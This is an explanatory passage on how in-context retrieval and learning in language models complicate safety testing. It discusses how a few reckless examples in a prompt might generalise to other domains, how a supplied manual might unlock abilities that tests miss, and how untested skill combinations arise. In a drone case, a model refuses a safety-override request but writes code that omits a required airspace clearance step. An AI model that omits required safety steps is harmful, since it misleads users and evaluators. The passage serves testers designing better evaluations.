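Retrieval can only bring out what the model learned in training, but this can include behaviour that the examples don't show. For example, GPT-3.5 answered the question in Lin and Lee's translation prompt instead of translating it. In Xie and colleagues' theory, this can happen because the demonstrations select a whole concept.

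More worryingly, the same theory suggests that a few examples of reckless medical advice might lead a model to give reckless advice about money or electrical wiring too. The examples fit the concept of a careless adviser as well as that of bad medicine, and the model might retrieve the broader concept. This is an inference from the theory, and the translation example supports it only weakly. Testers can check it by putting narrow harmful examples in a prompt and then asking about unrelated subjects, since further medical questions would not reveal the wider change.

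Learning can create a gap between what a test finds and what a model can do with a different prompt, because part of the behaviour comes from the prompt itself. A tester who gave models the CL-bench tasks without the accompanying documents would have found almost no ability to do them, although the best model solved nearly a quarter with the documents. A model that seems unable to do something harmful might likewise be able to do it if given the right manual, but this is again an inference, since CL-bench doesn't measure harmful abilities.

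If models compose known tasks, as Li and colleagues propose, testing each skill alone also misses new combinations of them. A model with 100 simple skills could use two different ones in order in 9,900 ways, and three in 970,200. Many of these combinations won't work, since models often carry out only one of two demonstrated operations, but testers can't tell in advance which ones will work.

The failures can also be new. In one CL-bench task, the prompt contained the manual for an invented drone-delivery system, and the user demanded a function that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, which did not exist, but the alternative it wrote left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required. A general test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests would have counted the refusal as a success, and only someone with the manual could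 have noticed the omission.

There is a good case that the forum can judge how well its prompt works without knowing whether the model retrieves or learns. It can run 1,000 randomly chosen comments through its actual prompt and count the mistakes. If there are none, the error rate on such comments is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, whatever happens inside the model. A cipher gap would be much less useful to the moderators, because it measures an average benefit on other texts and not whether the model follows their policy.

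This argument holds for a fixed prompt and a steady supply of similar inputs. It is weaker for the developer of a general model, who can't draw a random sample of documents and examples that users have yet to write. The distinction between retrieval and learning helps that developer decide what to test. Because the model might retrieve a task it learned in training, the developer has reason to try short prompts with a few suggestive examples and then change the subject. Long prompts with invented rules, unfamiliar manuals and many demonstrations are also worth testing, since the model might learn a new task from them.
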